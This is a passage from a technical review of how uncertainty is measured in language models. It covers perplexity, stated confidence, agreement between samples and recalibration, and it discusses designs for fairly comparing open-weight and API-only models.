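Using each model's own mean as the threshold removes differences in the average level of the scores, but not in the shape of their distribution. Suppose one model states 10% uncertainty for three questions and 50% for seven. Its mean is 38%, and seven of the ten scores are above it. Suppose another model's perplexities are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 32 and 60. Its mean is 20, and only two scores are above it. If both models answered everything correctly, the first would be retested on seven questions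 and the second on two.

The results table does not give the number of retests, but a minimum can be calculated from it. GPT-4o's accuracy on rare questions fell 61.0 points from 86.5% in the first round. Only retested answers could contribute to that fall, so Zong and colleagues must have retested at least 71% of GPT-4o's correct answers on rare questions. The minimum for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is 20%, but the true figure could be much higher if Llama passed most of its retests or if many of its wrong answers became successes.

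GPT-4o's average stated uncertainty was 28.41% on common questions and 45.81% on rare ones. If the threshold was GPT-4o's overall mean, about 37%, its stated uncertainty would tend to be above the threshold on rare questions and below it on common ones. This is consistent with GPT-4o's much larger loss on rare questions.

The effect of the distribution's shape on the open-weight models is harder to judge. A few very high perplexities can leave fewer than half of the questions above the mean. If the script also averaged over the examples, it would have compressed those extremes and brought the share of questions above the mean closer to half. Checking this would require the individual scores. The argument therefore concerns what the selection rule can do and doesn't measure how much of GPT-4o's loss the rule caused.

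First-round accuracy adds a further imbalance. GPT-4o had answered 86.5% of the rare questions correctly, so it could improve on only 13.5%, and it could lose any correct answer whose question was selected. Llama had answered 69.1% correctly, so it could improve on 30.9% and had fewer correct answers to lose.

The second round still shows that GPT-4o's first-round accuracy overstated how securely it knew the rare facts. On at least 61% of the rare questions, it picked the right option in the first round and later misjudged one or more of the four statements. The results don't show whether Llama's knowledge was more secure, because Llama may have been retested on a much smaller share of questions. Zong and colleagues considered using the true-or-false test from the start but chose two rounds to see how performance changed. Giving every model the true-or-false test on every question would have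 made the comparison independent of the uncertainty measures.

### Common and rare entities within one model

Zong and colleagues designed the benchmark to compare common and rare questions. That comparison remains largely valid, because the uncertainty measure for a given model and prompt is the same for both kinds of question. Every model had higher uncertainty on rare questions under every prompt, and nearly all had lower accuracy.

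For perplexity, the rare-name problem remains, because the name of the entity is part of the scored text. The two Falcon 7B models suggest that the effect is large:

| Model, no examples | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | Perplexity, common | Perplexity, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.1% | 70.0% | 58.97 | 87.05 |
| Falcon 7B | 18.2% | 17.9% | 62.33 | 92.92 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 25.7% | 25.7% | 88.88 | 128.75 |

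Perplexity rose by 48% for Llama, 49% for Falcon 7B and 45% for Falcon 7B Instruct. Llama's accuracy fell by 10 points, while the Falcon models, which did no better than guessing, were about equally accurate on both kinds of question. The Falcon models may have known some of the answers but been unable to handle the multiple-choice format, so their similar scores do not prove that they knew both kinds equally well. Still, their results show that perplexity can rise by nearly half without any visible loss of accuracy.

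GPT-4o's stated uncertainty does not include the probability of the name's tokens, though an unfamiliar name could still lead the model to state a higher number. Without examples, its average stated uncertainty rose from 14.2% on common questions to 31.0% on rare ones, while its error rate rose from 6.1% to 14.2%. If the stated percentages are read as the chance of a wrong answer, they were correctly higher for rare entities but too high for both kinds of question.

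## What rescaling, ranking and recalibration can and cannot repair

A perplexity of 7 and a stated confidence of 85% are not on the same scale, but there are several ways to convert them to one. A researcher can rescale perplexity to between 0 and 1, standardise each model's scores, compare ranks instead of values, or fit a function that turns each score into a probability of being correct. Some of these conversions are useful, but none of them lets a researcher treat a difference between the two measures as a difference in knowledge.

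### Order, differences and ratios

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurements by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale, such as places in a race, gives only the order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also has equal steps, so averages make sense. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a zero that means none of the quantity, so it makes sense to call one value twice another.

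Perplexity is calculated exactly from token probabilities, but at best it can only rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. A rise from 2 to 4 does not necessarily add as much risk of error as a rise from 4 to 6. Stated confidence has the same limitation unless it is calibrated.

If a measure is only ordinal, rescaling it can change which group has the higher average, even when the rescaling keeps every individual value in the same order. Suppose a model's answers to two common questions both have a perplexity of 10, and its answers to two rare questions have perplexities of 2 and 30. The rare questions have the higher mean perplexity (16 against 10) but the lower mean log-perplexity (2.05 against 2.30, in natural logs).

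| | Common | Rare | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean perplexity | 10 | 16 | Rare |
| Mean log-perplexity | 2.30 | 2.05 | Common |

Taking logarithms leaves the order of the four answers unchanged, but it reverses the comparison between the two averages.

### Fitting perplexity into the range from 0 to 1

The simplest conversion is the token score, 1 divided by perplexity. It loses no information, because anyone can invert it again, and it ranks the answers exactly as perplexity does. But many other functions also equal 1 at a perplexity of 1 and fall towards 0 as perplexity rises. Four of them give these values for a perplexity of 7:

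| Function | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 / PPL | 0.14 |
| 2 / (1 + PPL) | 0.25 |
| 1 / (1 + log PPL) | 0.34 |
| 1 / √PPL | 0.38 |

The first two functions make the open-weight model look less certain than an API-only model that states 30% confidence, and the last two make it look more certain.

Of the four scores, the token score has the best claim to be read as a probability, since it is at least an average of probabilities, but it may hardly change when accuracy drops sharply. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) computed the token score of the final answer to maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.4% of GSM8K and 35.0% of the harder GSMHard correctly, and the ECE of its token score was 0.165 and 0.615 respectively. If the scores were too high throughout, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives average scores of about 0.99 and 0.97, which would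 mean that the token score fell by about 2 points while accuracy fell by 47. Scoring the whole response, including the reasoning, lowered the ECE to 0.117 on GSM8K and 0.320 on GSMHard.

Another option is min–max scaling, which assigns 0 to the lowest score in a dataset and 1 to the highest. A single extreme score can then shift all the others. *LM-Polygraph*, the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, compared this method and a quantile-based version with two methods that also use the quality of the answers. The latter two came much closer to the true quality for almost every uncertainty measure. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) found the same with T5-3B, an older model that writes database queries. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.17 after min–max scaling and between 0.106 and 0.108 after two kinds of recalibration.

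### Standardising within each model

To standardise a score, a researcher subtracts the model's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Standardising scores within each model keeps the order of its answers and the relative distances between them, but removes its average level and spread. Every model then has a mean of 0, however much it knows, so the averages can no longer be used to compare models.

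A researcher could still measure, in standard deviations, how far each model's confidence drops from common questions to rare ones, and compare the results. Suppose one model's stated confidence drops from 92% to 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and another's drops from 80% to 65% with a standard deviation of 30 points. Both drops equal half a standard deviation. A model that states 95% in almost every answer has a small standard deviation, so a trivial change in its confidence can look as large as a substantial change in another model's.

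Percentile ranks discard even more because they keep only the order of a model's scores, and every model's average answer falls at about its own 50th percentile. ComparisonQA uses a cruder form of the same idea, comparing each score with the model's own mean.

### Comparing AUROC

Unlike an average rank, AUROC can differ between models, and it is a legitimate common scale for perplexities and percentages. But it measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so a model that knows little can still have a high AUROC.

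Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured accuracy and AUROC in four open-weight models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the average logprob of each answer as the confidence score:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 |

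The least accurate model has the highest AUROC and the most accurate has the lowest. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and on a second set of questions, a related measure of how informative the scores were had no rank correlation with accuracy. The AUROCs also depend on how the answers are marked. Mistral had the highest AUROC, 0.855, in earlier versions of the paper, but fell to third when Cacioli corrected a marking program that had failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences.

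*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found a similar mismatch on 108 diagnostic questions. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano (96.3% against 94.4%) but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873). These AUROCs are based on only four wrong answers from mini and six from nano. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined.

### Rank-calibration

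AUROC requires answers that are either right or wrong, so when a task produces partial scores, researchers have to choose a cut-off for "right". When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, negative log-likelihood looked worse than other uncertainty measures with a cut-off below 0.2 and better than all of them with a cut-off above 0.8. They could not use calibration error to compare the measures instead, because some ran from 0 to 1 while semantic entropy could exceed 100. To avoid both problems, they proposed rank-calibration, which checks whether higher uncertainty goes with lower-quality answers, whatever the range of the measure.

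Let U be the uncertainty of a randomly chosen answer, and let r(u) be the expected correctness of answers whose uncertainty is u. The measure is rank-calibrated if, for every value u,

P(U ≤ u) = P(r(U) ≥ r(u))

An answer in the lowest 10% for uncertainty should therefore be in the highest 10% for expected correctness. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between the two sides:

RCE = E | P(r(U′) ≥ r(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U) |

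Here U′ is the uncertainty of a second, independently chosen answer. In practice, Huang and colleagues sort the answers by uncertainty into equal groups and compare that order with the order of the groups' average correctness. Suppose two models have these results:

| Group | Accuracy, model A | Accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least uncertain) | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 20% |
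| 4 (most uncertain) | 30% | 5% |

In both models, groups 2 and 3 are in the wrong order. Of the three other groups, one is less uncertain than group 2 and two are more accurate, so group 2 has a gap of 1/3. Group 3 has a gap of the same size, and groups 1 and 4 have none. The RCE is the average of the four gaps, 0.167 for both models, although model A answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and model B only 16.25%. RCE is designed to evaluate the uncertainty measure independently of the model's accuracy.

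In the main results, a measure's rank-calibration error (RCE) also depends on the questions. These results are for Llama 2 7B Chat, with correctness based on word overlap with a reference answer. An RCE of 0 is perfect, and a continuous score with no information about correctness has an RCE of 0.5.

| Measure | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.022 | 0.211 | 0.053 |
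| Semantic entropy | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.210 |
| Disagreement between sampled answers | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 |

Negative log-likelihood did best of the three on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, whose questions are about a supplied passage, but did much worse than the other two on Natural Questions.

Huang and colleagues also proved a link between rank-calibration and ordinary calibration. If answers are either right or wrong and an uncertainty measure is perfectly rank-calibrated, exactly one decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence, and recalibration tries to find that function.

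### Recalibrating to the probability of being correct

Recalibration has the strongest claim to provide a common scale, because it converts every score, whether a perplexity or a stated percentage, into an estimated probability of being correct. The researcher marks a sample of a model's answers and fits a function from score to correctness. The usual methods are:

- Histogram binning sorts the scores into groups and gives each group its share of correct answers.
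- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises, and finds the boundaries from the data.
- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))), to the score s by adjusting the two numbers a and b.
- Temperature scaling adjusts a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme.

The choice among the first three methods often makes little difference. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), their expected calibration error (ECE) differed by 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

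Recalibration can bring the two measures close together. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) took token scores and stated confidence from the same models and recalibrated each with labelled examples. In one set of results, Platt scaling had these effects:

| Model | Score | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
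| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Token score | 0.334 | 0.019 | 0.219 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Stated confidence | 0.464 | 0.020 | 0.396 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Token score | 0.194 | 0.050 | 0.269 | 0.230 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stated confidence | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.434 | 0.227 |

Stated confidence was far worse than the token score for both models before recalibration but slightly better on the Brier score afterwards, so most of its disadvantage came from its overall level being off.

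A better level cannot supply information that the score lacks. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the expected squared error of a recalibrated score into three parts:

error = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

Outcome noise is the variation in correctness that nobody could predict from the question and answer. Mapping error is the mismatch between the stated confidence and the true share of correct answers at that confidence. Recalibration can change only the mapping error. In one example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% are right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the score perfectly calibrated and lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. Checking the units would remove the remaining 0.16, but recalibration cannot, because every answer has the same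 score and no function of that score can identify the wrong ones.

Recalibration also usually preserves the ranking, including its errors. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Platt scaling of stated confidence produced an increasing function in all 22 combinations of model and task, so it changed the confidence values but not which answers a user would keep when rejecting the least confident ones.

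Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, show that two scores from the same model can still differ considerably after recalibration. They tested Gemma 2 2B, almost entirely on questions about supplied passages. After Platt scaling, every score had an ECE of at most 0.020. The Brier score was 0.10 for the average logprob of the answer and 0.15 for stated confidence. The latter was barely better than the 0.16 for a constant equal to the model's accuracy. The AUROC stayed at 0.80 for average logprob and 0.57 for stated confidence.

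### Why the average adds nothing to accuracy

Suppose recalibration works perfectly for both an open-weight and an API-only model. A researcher might then hope to compare the models' average confidence. Let A be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With right-or-wrong marking, r(u) is the probability that an answer with score u is correct, so the recalibrated confidence of an answer is r(U). Its average is

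E[r(U)] = E[ E[A | U] ] = E[A] = accuracy

In the middle step, averaging the accuracy within each score level, weighted by how many answers have that score, gives the accuracy over all answers. This holds for any score, even a random one. If two models have average recalibrated confidences of 75% and 85%, their accuracies are also 75% and 85%, which the researcher could have reported without measuring confidence.

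The spread of recalibrated confidence depends on the measure. If a model answers 225 of 300 questions correctly, an uninformative score recalibrates to 0.75 for every answer. An informative score for the same model might recalibrate to 0.95 for 200 answers, of which 190 are right, and to 0.35 for the other 100, of which 35 are right.

| | Uninformative score | Informative score |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.75 for all | 0.95 for two thirds, 0.35 for the rest |
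| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.28 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The model and its answers are the same in both columns. If a study used the informative score for an open-weight model and the uninformative one for an identical API-only model, the open-weight model would seem much better at detecting its own errors.

Real scores differ in the same way. For Gemma 2 2B, Alves and Vermeersch report that the variance of accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores was 0.051 for the answer's average logprob and 0.012 for stated confidence. Recalibrated confidence would therefore have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points for average logprob and 11 for stated confidence. They took the stated confidence from a separate set of generated answers, but the model's accuracy was almost the same in both sets.

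A researcher can estimate accuracy on unmarked answers by fitting the recalibration function on one set of questions, applying it to the new set and averaging the recalibrated confidence. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the function still holds for the new questions.

### When the fitted function stops working

A fitted function describes how often one model was right at each score on one kind of question. Harder questions can make it inaccurate even if the score separates right from wrong answers as well as before. Suppose the model with the informative score is given questions that it answers correctly only 40% of the time. As before, 84% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones receive the high score. The high score now means an 81% chance of being right instead of 95%, and the low score means 11% instead of 35%. The old function would give an average confidence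 of 60%, which is 20 points too high, while AUROC would remain 0.86.

Ma and colleagues tested such transfers with the average probability of the final answer's tokens. They fitted recalibration functions on answers from Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B and applied them unchanged to a different dataset or model. The table gives the change in ECE compared with no recalibration, so positive numbers mean recalibration made the score worse.

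| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |

The improvements on GSMHard were probably easy to achieve, because Llama's raw scores there were so overconfident that almost any reduction would have helped. The most serious failure is in the last row, where temperature scaling raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.824. The new ECE equals the model's accuracy, which happens when a function gives nearly every answer a confidence close to zero. The temperature that suited Qwen was 3.90, more than twice the 1.82 that suited Llama.

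Changes to the input can also make recalibration less effective. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested Laya, a model that outputs a probability without writing text. Putting the input in capital letters lowered its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A recalibration function fitted on the original text reduced the ECE on capitalised text to 0.169, while one fitted on capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. Token scores can also vary with the prompt, and the same answer can score very differently in another context.

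Each statistical correction needs its own assumption. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a researcher can reweight old questions to resemble new ones if the old set covers the new material and the model is still as likely to answer similar questions correctly. Dey and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict correctness and used its predictions on new, unmarked questions to refit the function. In six tests with two small models, this lowered the squared error by 4.9–16.4% compared with isotonic regression on the old questions. It worked less well when they kept the underlying problems the same but renamed the entities, reordered the facts or added irrelevant text. Refitting with marked answers to the altered versions did better in those tests.

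### Deciding when each model should abstain

Recalibration works well for deciding which of a model's answers to accept. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a human review costs c, accepting an answer is worthwhile when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − c. Each model can have its own score and its own recalibration function, because this decision doesn't require comparing one model's confidence with another's.

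For the model with 75% accuracy and a review cost of 0.2, the uninformative score puts every answer below the threshold of 0.8, so a person reviews them all at a cost of 0.2 each. With the informative score, the system accepts two thirds of the answers, of which 5% are wrong, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The average cost is then (2/3 × 0.05) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.10, half that of the uninformative score, although both scores have the same average confidence.

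Small errors near the threshold can have large effects. At a review cost of 0.1, Dey and colleagues found that the share of one Qwen model's maths answers that were accepted fell from 73.0% to zero, because adapting the function had lowered the model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. Thresholds also need testing on new answers. When Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for 97% accuracy on one of their trained scores, only 94.2% of the accepted answers in the held-out data were correct, so the error rate was almost twice the target.

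A user choosing between systems can compare the share of questions that each one answers at a required accuracy. This works with either perplexity or stated confidence, because the result is a count of accepted answers. But the result depends on both the model and the score used. At a target accuracy of 90%, Alves and Vermeersch could accept 71.8% of Gemma 2 2B's answers using the average logprob and none using stated confidence.

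## Study designs that allow open-weight and API-only models to be compared

To compare the uncertainty of open-weight and API-only models, a study has to take the same measure from both groups or establish how two different measures are related. Counting accepted answers helps a user choose between systems, but it doesn't show which system is more uncertain.

### Asking every model for its confidence

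The design that needs the least computation asks every model to state its confidence, using the same prompt. It adds only a few tokens to each reply and works through any interface. Zong and colleagues decided against it for the open-weight models in ComparisonQA, partly because Llama 3 8B Instruct often left out the score. That reason is weaker now. Kim and Kang used the same model and four other small ones, and could read at least 89.8% of the replies in every setting. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight reasoning models and had to drop fewer than 1% of the questions for lack of any reply in the required format.

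A particular prompt wording can still cause most requests for a confidence to fail. Karmakar and Chatterjee worded the task in several ways and then, in a follow-up request, asked for a confidence. With one wording, their program could read a confidence in only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies on a sentiment task. With three other wordings, the share ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the task.

API-only models can also fail to give a confidence when asked. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, built ARGUS, a benchmark in which a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and replies with the coordinates of a click. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies left out the requested confidence.

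ARGUS is a good example of how to treat the two groups equally. It tests 27 uncertainty scores on four open-weight models, many of which need access to the model's internals. The three API-only models do not provide that access. Kumar and colleagues dropped the affected scores instead of putting substitutes under the same names, which left eight scores with identical formulas for both groups. One of the eight is stated confidence. Its average AUROC for separating right clicks from wrong ones was:

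| Group | Models | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist open-weight | UI-TARS 1.5 7B, POINTS-GUI-G 8B | 0.539 |
| General open-weight | Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72B | 0.597 |
| API-only | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.684 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the general models may have done better than the specialist ones because of instruction tuning, and that the API-only models may have done better still because of greater capability or self-knowledge. They describe these differences without claiming a single cause.

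The API-only average also combines very different results. The means calculated from the published results are 0.825 for Gemini, 0.673 for GPT-5.4 and 0.553 for Claude, which puts Claude below the general open-weight models. Without Gemini, the API-only average falls to 0.613.

Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact. On ScreenSpot-V2, one of the four tests, its AUROC was 0.966. Of its 273 scored replies, 148 had the maximum uncertainty and were right 2% of the time, while the other 125 had low uncertainty and were right 95.2% of the time. Kumar and colleagues consider this a genuine signal. But those 148 are 54% of the scored replies, close to the share of Gemini's replies that contained no confidence. If the analysis counted missing values as maximum uncertainty, the score would mostly detect incomplete replies. Kumar and colleagues report that they recorded missing values as missing, so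 this is only a possibility. The individual records could settle it.

Treating the models equally also understated what GPT-5.4 can do. Kumar and colleagues allowed no tools, and GPT-5.4 hit the target in 36.7% of the tasks on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder test. It reaches 85.4% when it can crop and enlarge the screenshot.

The main remaining bias is that models have different reporting habits. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number. If two models respond differently to a change of format, the format can determine which one looks more certain.

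A narrow range of replies can also make a model look consistent. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) checked whether models answered when their stated confidence was above a threshold and declined when it was below. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 did well on this check, but only because they almost always stated confidence above the threshold and almost always answered.

### Measuring agreement between repeated answers

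Agreement between repeated answers, which Nakkiran and colleagues used as a confidence score, also requires only text. It is the share of n replies that give the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and gives "Canberra" 14 times, "Sydney" five times and "Melbourne" once. Its agreement is 70%. If p is the true share, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.10

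and a 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. Halving the standard error would take 80 samples. Twenty samples are therefore too few for a precise statement about one question, although the random error largely averages out over a thousand questions.

Averaging does not remove a second error. The most common answer in a small sample tends to have a larger share than it would in a long run of replies. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true agreement is 50%, but the expected result is:

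| Samples per question | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 20 | 59% |

Certainty scores are not comparable between models sampled different numbers of times. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) used 20 samples per question for most models, but five for DeepSeek-V3.2 and three for DeepSeek-R1. On questions where a model's answers are evenly split, it would look 16 percentage points more certain with three samples than with 20.

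Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the selection rule favours likely tokens. At temperature τ, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The more likely answer makes up 70% of replies at a temperature of 1, about 80% at 0.6 and nearly all of them close to 0. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) likewise notes that consistency at temperature 0 is almost perfect by construction.

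Del and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations and used a temperature of 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for the other two models. These settings are reasonable for getting good answers, but a difference in average agreement could come from the difference in temperature. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that the best temperature for accuracy also depends on the number of samples. Higher temperatures made single answers less accurate but made the majority answer more accurate when there were many samples. With few samples, lower temperatures worked better. Researchers comparing agreement should therefore choose one temperature and one number of samples in advance and use them for every model.

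Agreement between replies is also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. The model can consider several answers and discard all but one within a single reply, so disagreement that would have appeared between replies may no longer be visible there. Providers of API-only models often hide this reasoning. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with short and long reasoning at matched token budgets and found that agreement was a much weaker signal of correctness after long reasoning, while stated confidence remained useful.

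Their average AUROCs for the three reasoning models were:

| Score | Samples | Maths | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mean of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Agreement between two samples can only be 50% or 100%, so many answers tie. The mean of agreement and stated confidence did better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. Needing fewer samples matters because Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each one. The combined score needs only text, so it could serve as a common measure for ranking answers from open-weight and API-only models. Its value would still depend on temperature and on how each model reports confidence.

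Nan and colleagues reported no perplexity for GPT-4o, but they measured agreement for both of their models, which could have filled the gap. On Natural Questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.745 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.693 for GPT-4o. The exact figures need some caution because the table lists identical stated-confidence results for the two models on another benchmark, probably through a copying error.

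High agreement between replies does not prove knowledge, and replies can disagree for reasons other than missing knowledge. When Nan and colleagues asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some replies named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen. Both answers are defensible because Meighen took over from Borden in July of that year.

### Using token probabilities in a shared format

Where an API returns logprobs, a researcher can compute the same token-based score for open-weight and API-only models. The answers should be short and in the same format, such as a single letter, because perplexity over longer answers also reflects wording and length. Every model needs the same prompt, and the researcher must choose between raw and normalised letter probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.247 on average when the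 prompt contained worked examples, but by only 0.085 when it just moved the instruction.

Normalising requires the probabilities of all the answer letters, and an API may not return them all. Even with the 200 most likely tokens, Karmakar and Chatterjee saw all ten letters for only 78.6% of the questions in MMLU-Pro. The effect was small because the missing letters had very little probability. However, OpenAI returns at most 20 tokens. A careful comparison would cut the token lists from open-weight models to the same length.

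A design that requires logprobs from every model is inexpensive, but it excludes API-only models that don't return them. If an API returns logprobs only with reasoning switched off, the open-weight models must also answer without reasoning. Differences in post-training still affect the comparison.

If an API returns no logprobs but lets users switch off reasoning, researchers can approximate the probabilities by sampling. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter token at a temperature of 1, the share of replies that choose a letter estimates that letter's probability. Leaving out replies that are not one of the answer letters gives an estimate normalised over those letters. Researchers can check the method on open-weight models, where the exact probability is known. With 20 samples and a true probability of 0.7, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

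### Linking the measures through models that have both

Some studies may have to use perplexity for open-weight models and verbalised confidence for API-only models. They can still measure some of the open-weight models both ways, which links the two sets of results. Exam boards do something similar when they put shared questions in two versions of a test. Because both groups of students answer these questions, the board can tell whether one group scored lower because its version was harder or because the students knew less. ComparisonQA lacks this link because it measures no model both ways.

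Suppose three open-weight models have average token scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and state average confidences of 84%, 88% and 92%. A straight line fits these values exactly:

stated confidence = 0.60 + 0.4 × token score

An API-only model that states 90% would then be assigned a token score of 0.75.

This conversion assumes that the relationship found in the open-weight models also holds for the API-only model. Suppose the API-only model has a token score of 0.75 but typically states a confidence 10 points lower than the line predicts. It will state 80%, and the conversion will assign it a token score of 0.50. The 10-point difference in stated confidence produces an error of 0.25 in the token score. When stated confidence varies little between models, the line is flatter and these errors are larger.

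The assumption could easily fail, because models of similar ability can differ by 30 points in how confident they say they are, and API-only models may have had different post-training. ARGUS provides some indirect evidence. Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight shared scores by AUROC in Qwen2.5-VL 72B and in each API-only model, and compared the rankings on the same tests. The average rank correlation was 0.08 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.37), compared with 0.62 between open-weight models for the same eight scores. Knowing which scores worked best in one open-weight model therefore did little to predict which would work best in an API-only one. The rankings are based on how well scores detect errors, not on their average level, so they don't test the conversion directly, but they are a reason to doubt that a conversion would carry over.

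A researcher can test a link by fitting the line without one family of open-weight models and then measuring how far off its predictions are for that family. The line can also be tested on API-only models that still return logprobs. Only this second test checks whether the link extends to API-only models, and it can't cover those that don't return logprobs. The link also holds for at most one prompt and one scoring context, since Kim and Kang found that the context alone can change token scores greatly.

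### Borrowing another model's probabilities

GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities in 2023, so *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested using another model's probabilities instead. The study paired GPT-4's answers with confidence scores from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that answered the same multiple-choice questions separately. Each score was the probability Llama 2 gave to its own choice, even if GPT-4 had chosen a different option.

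They measured how well each score selects answers to keep. Their AUC is the average accuracy of the kept answers as the share kept increases from the most confident few to all of them. It should not be confused with AUROC. A random score has an AUC equal to the model's accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. The averages over 12 sets of questions were:

| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | AUC | AUROC |
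|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.65 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.69 |
| Weighted mean of both | 83.4% | 0.70 |

Llama 2's probability alone was only slightly better than GPT-4's stated confidence, but combining the two gave a larger improvement. GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions and used only eight different values, so even a tiny contribution from Llama 2's probability could put the tied answers in a useful order.

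One model's probabilities can be used to estimate confidence in another model's answers because the two models get many of the same questions wrong. Correctness on individual questions had a correlation of 0.39 between GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.19 between GPT-4 and the smaller Llama 2 13B. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model tends to be a better source of confidence estimates when this correlation is higher.

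Llama 2's probabilities predict GPT-4's errors without measuring GPT-4's uncertainty. Llama 2 would supply the same numbers for any other API-only model that answered the same questions, so every API-only model would have the same average confidence, however sure it was. These probabilities can help a user decide which answers to check, but they cannot show whether API-only models are more certain than open-weight ones.

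### What a paper should report

Karmakar and Chatterjee provide a checklist for evaluating small models, and much of it applies to comparisons between groups. Together with the requirements of the designs above, it suggests reporting the following:

| Measure | Details to report |
|---|---|
| All measures | Model version, access date, reasoning setting, full prompt and rule for marking answers |
| Perplexity or token score | Scored text, scoring context, method of averaging, and whether letter probabilities are raw or normalised |
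| Stated confidence | Wording and scale of the request, share of readable replies, range of values used, and mean confidence minus accuracy |
| Agreement | Number of samples, temperature, and rule for treating answers as the same |
| Linked or recalibrated scores | Models and questions used for fitting, and error on models left out |

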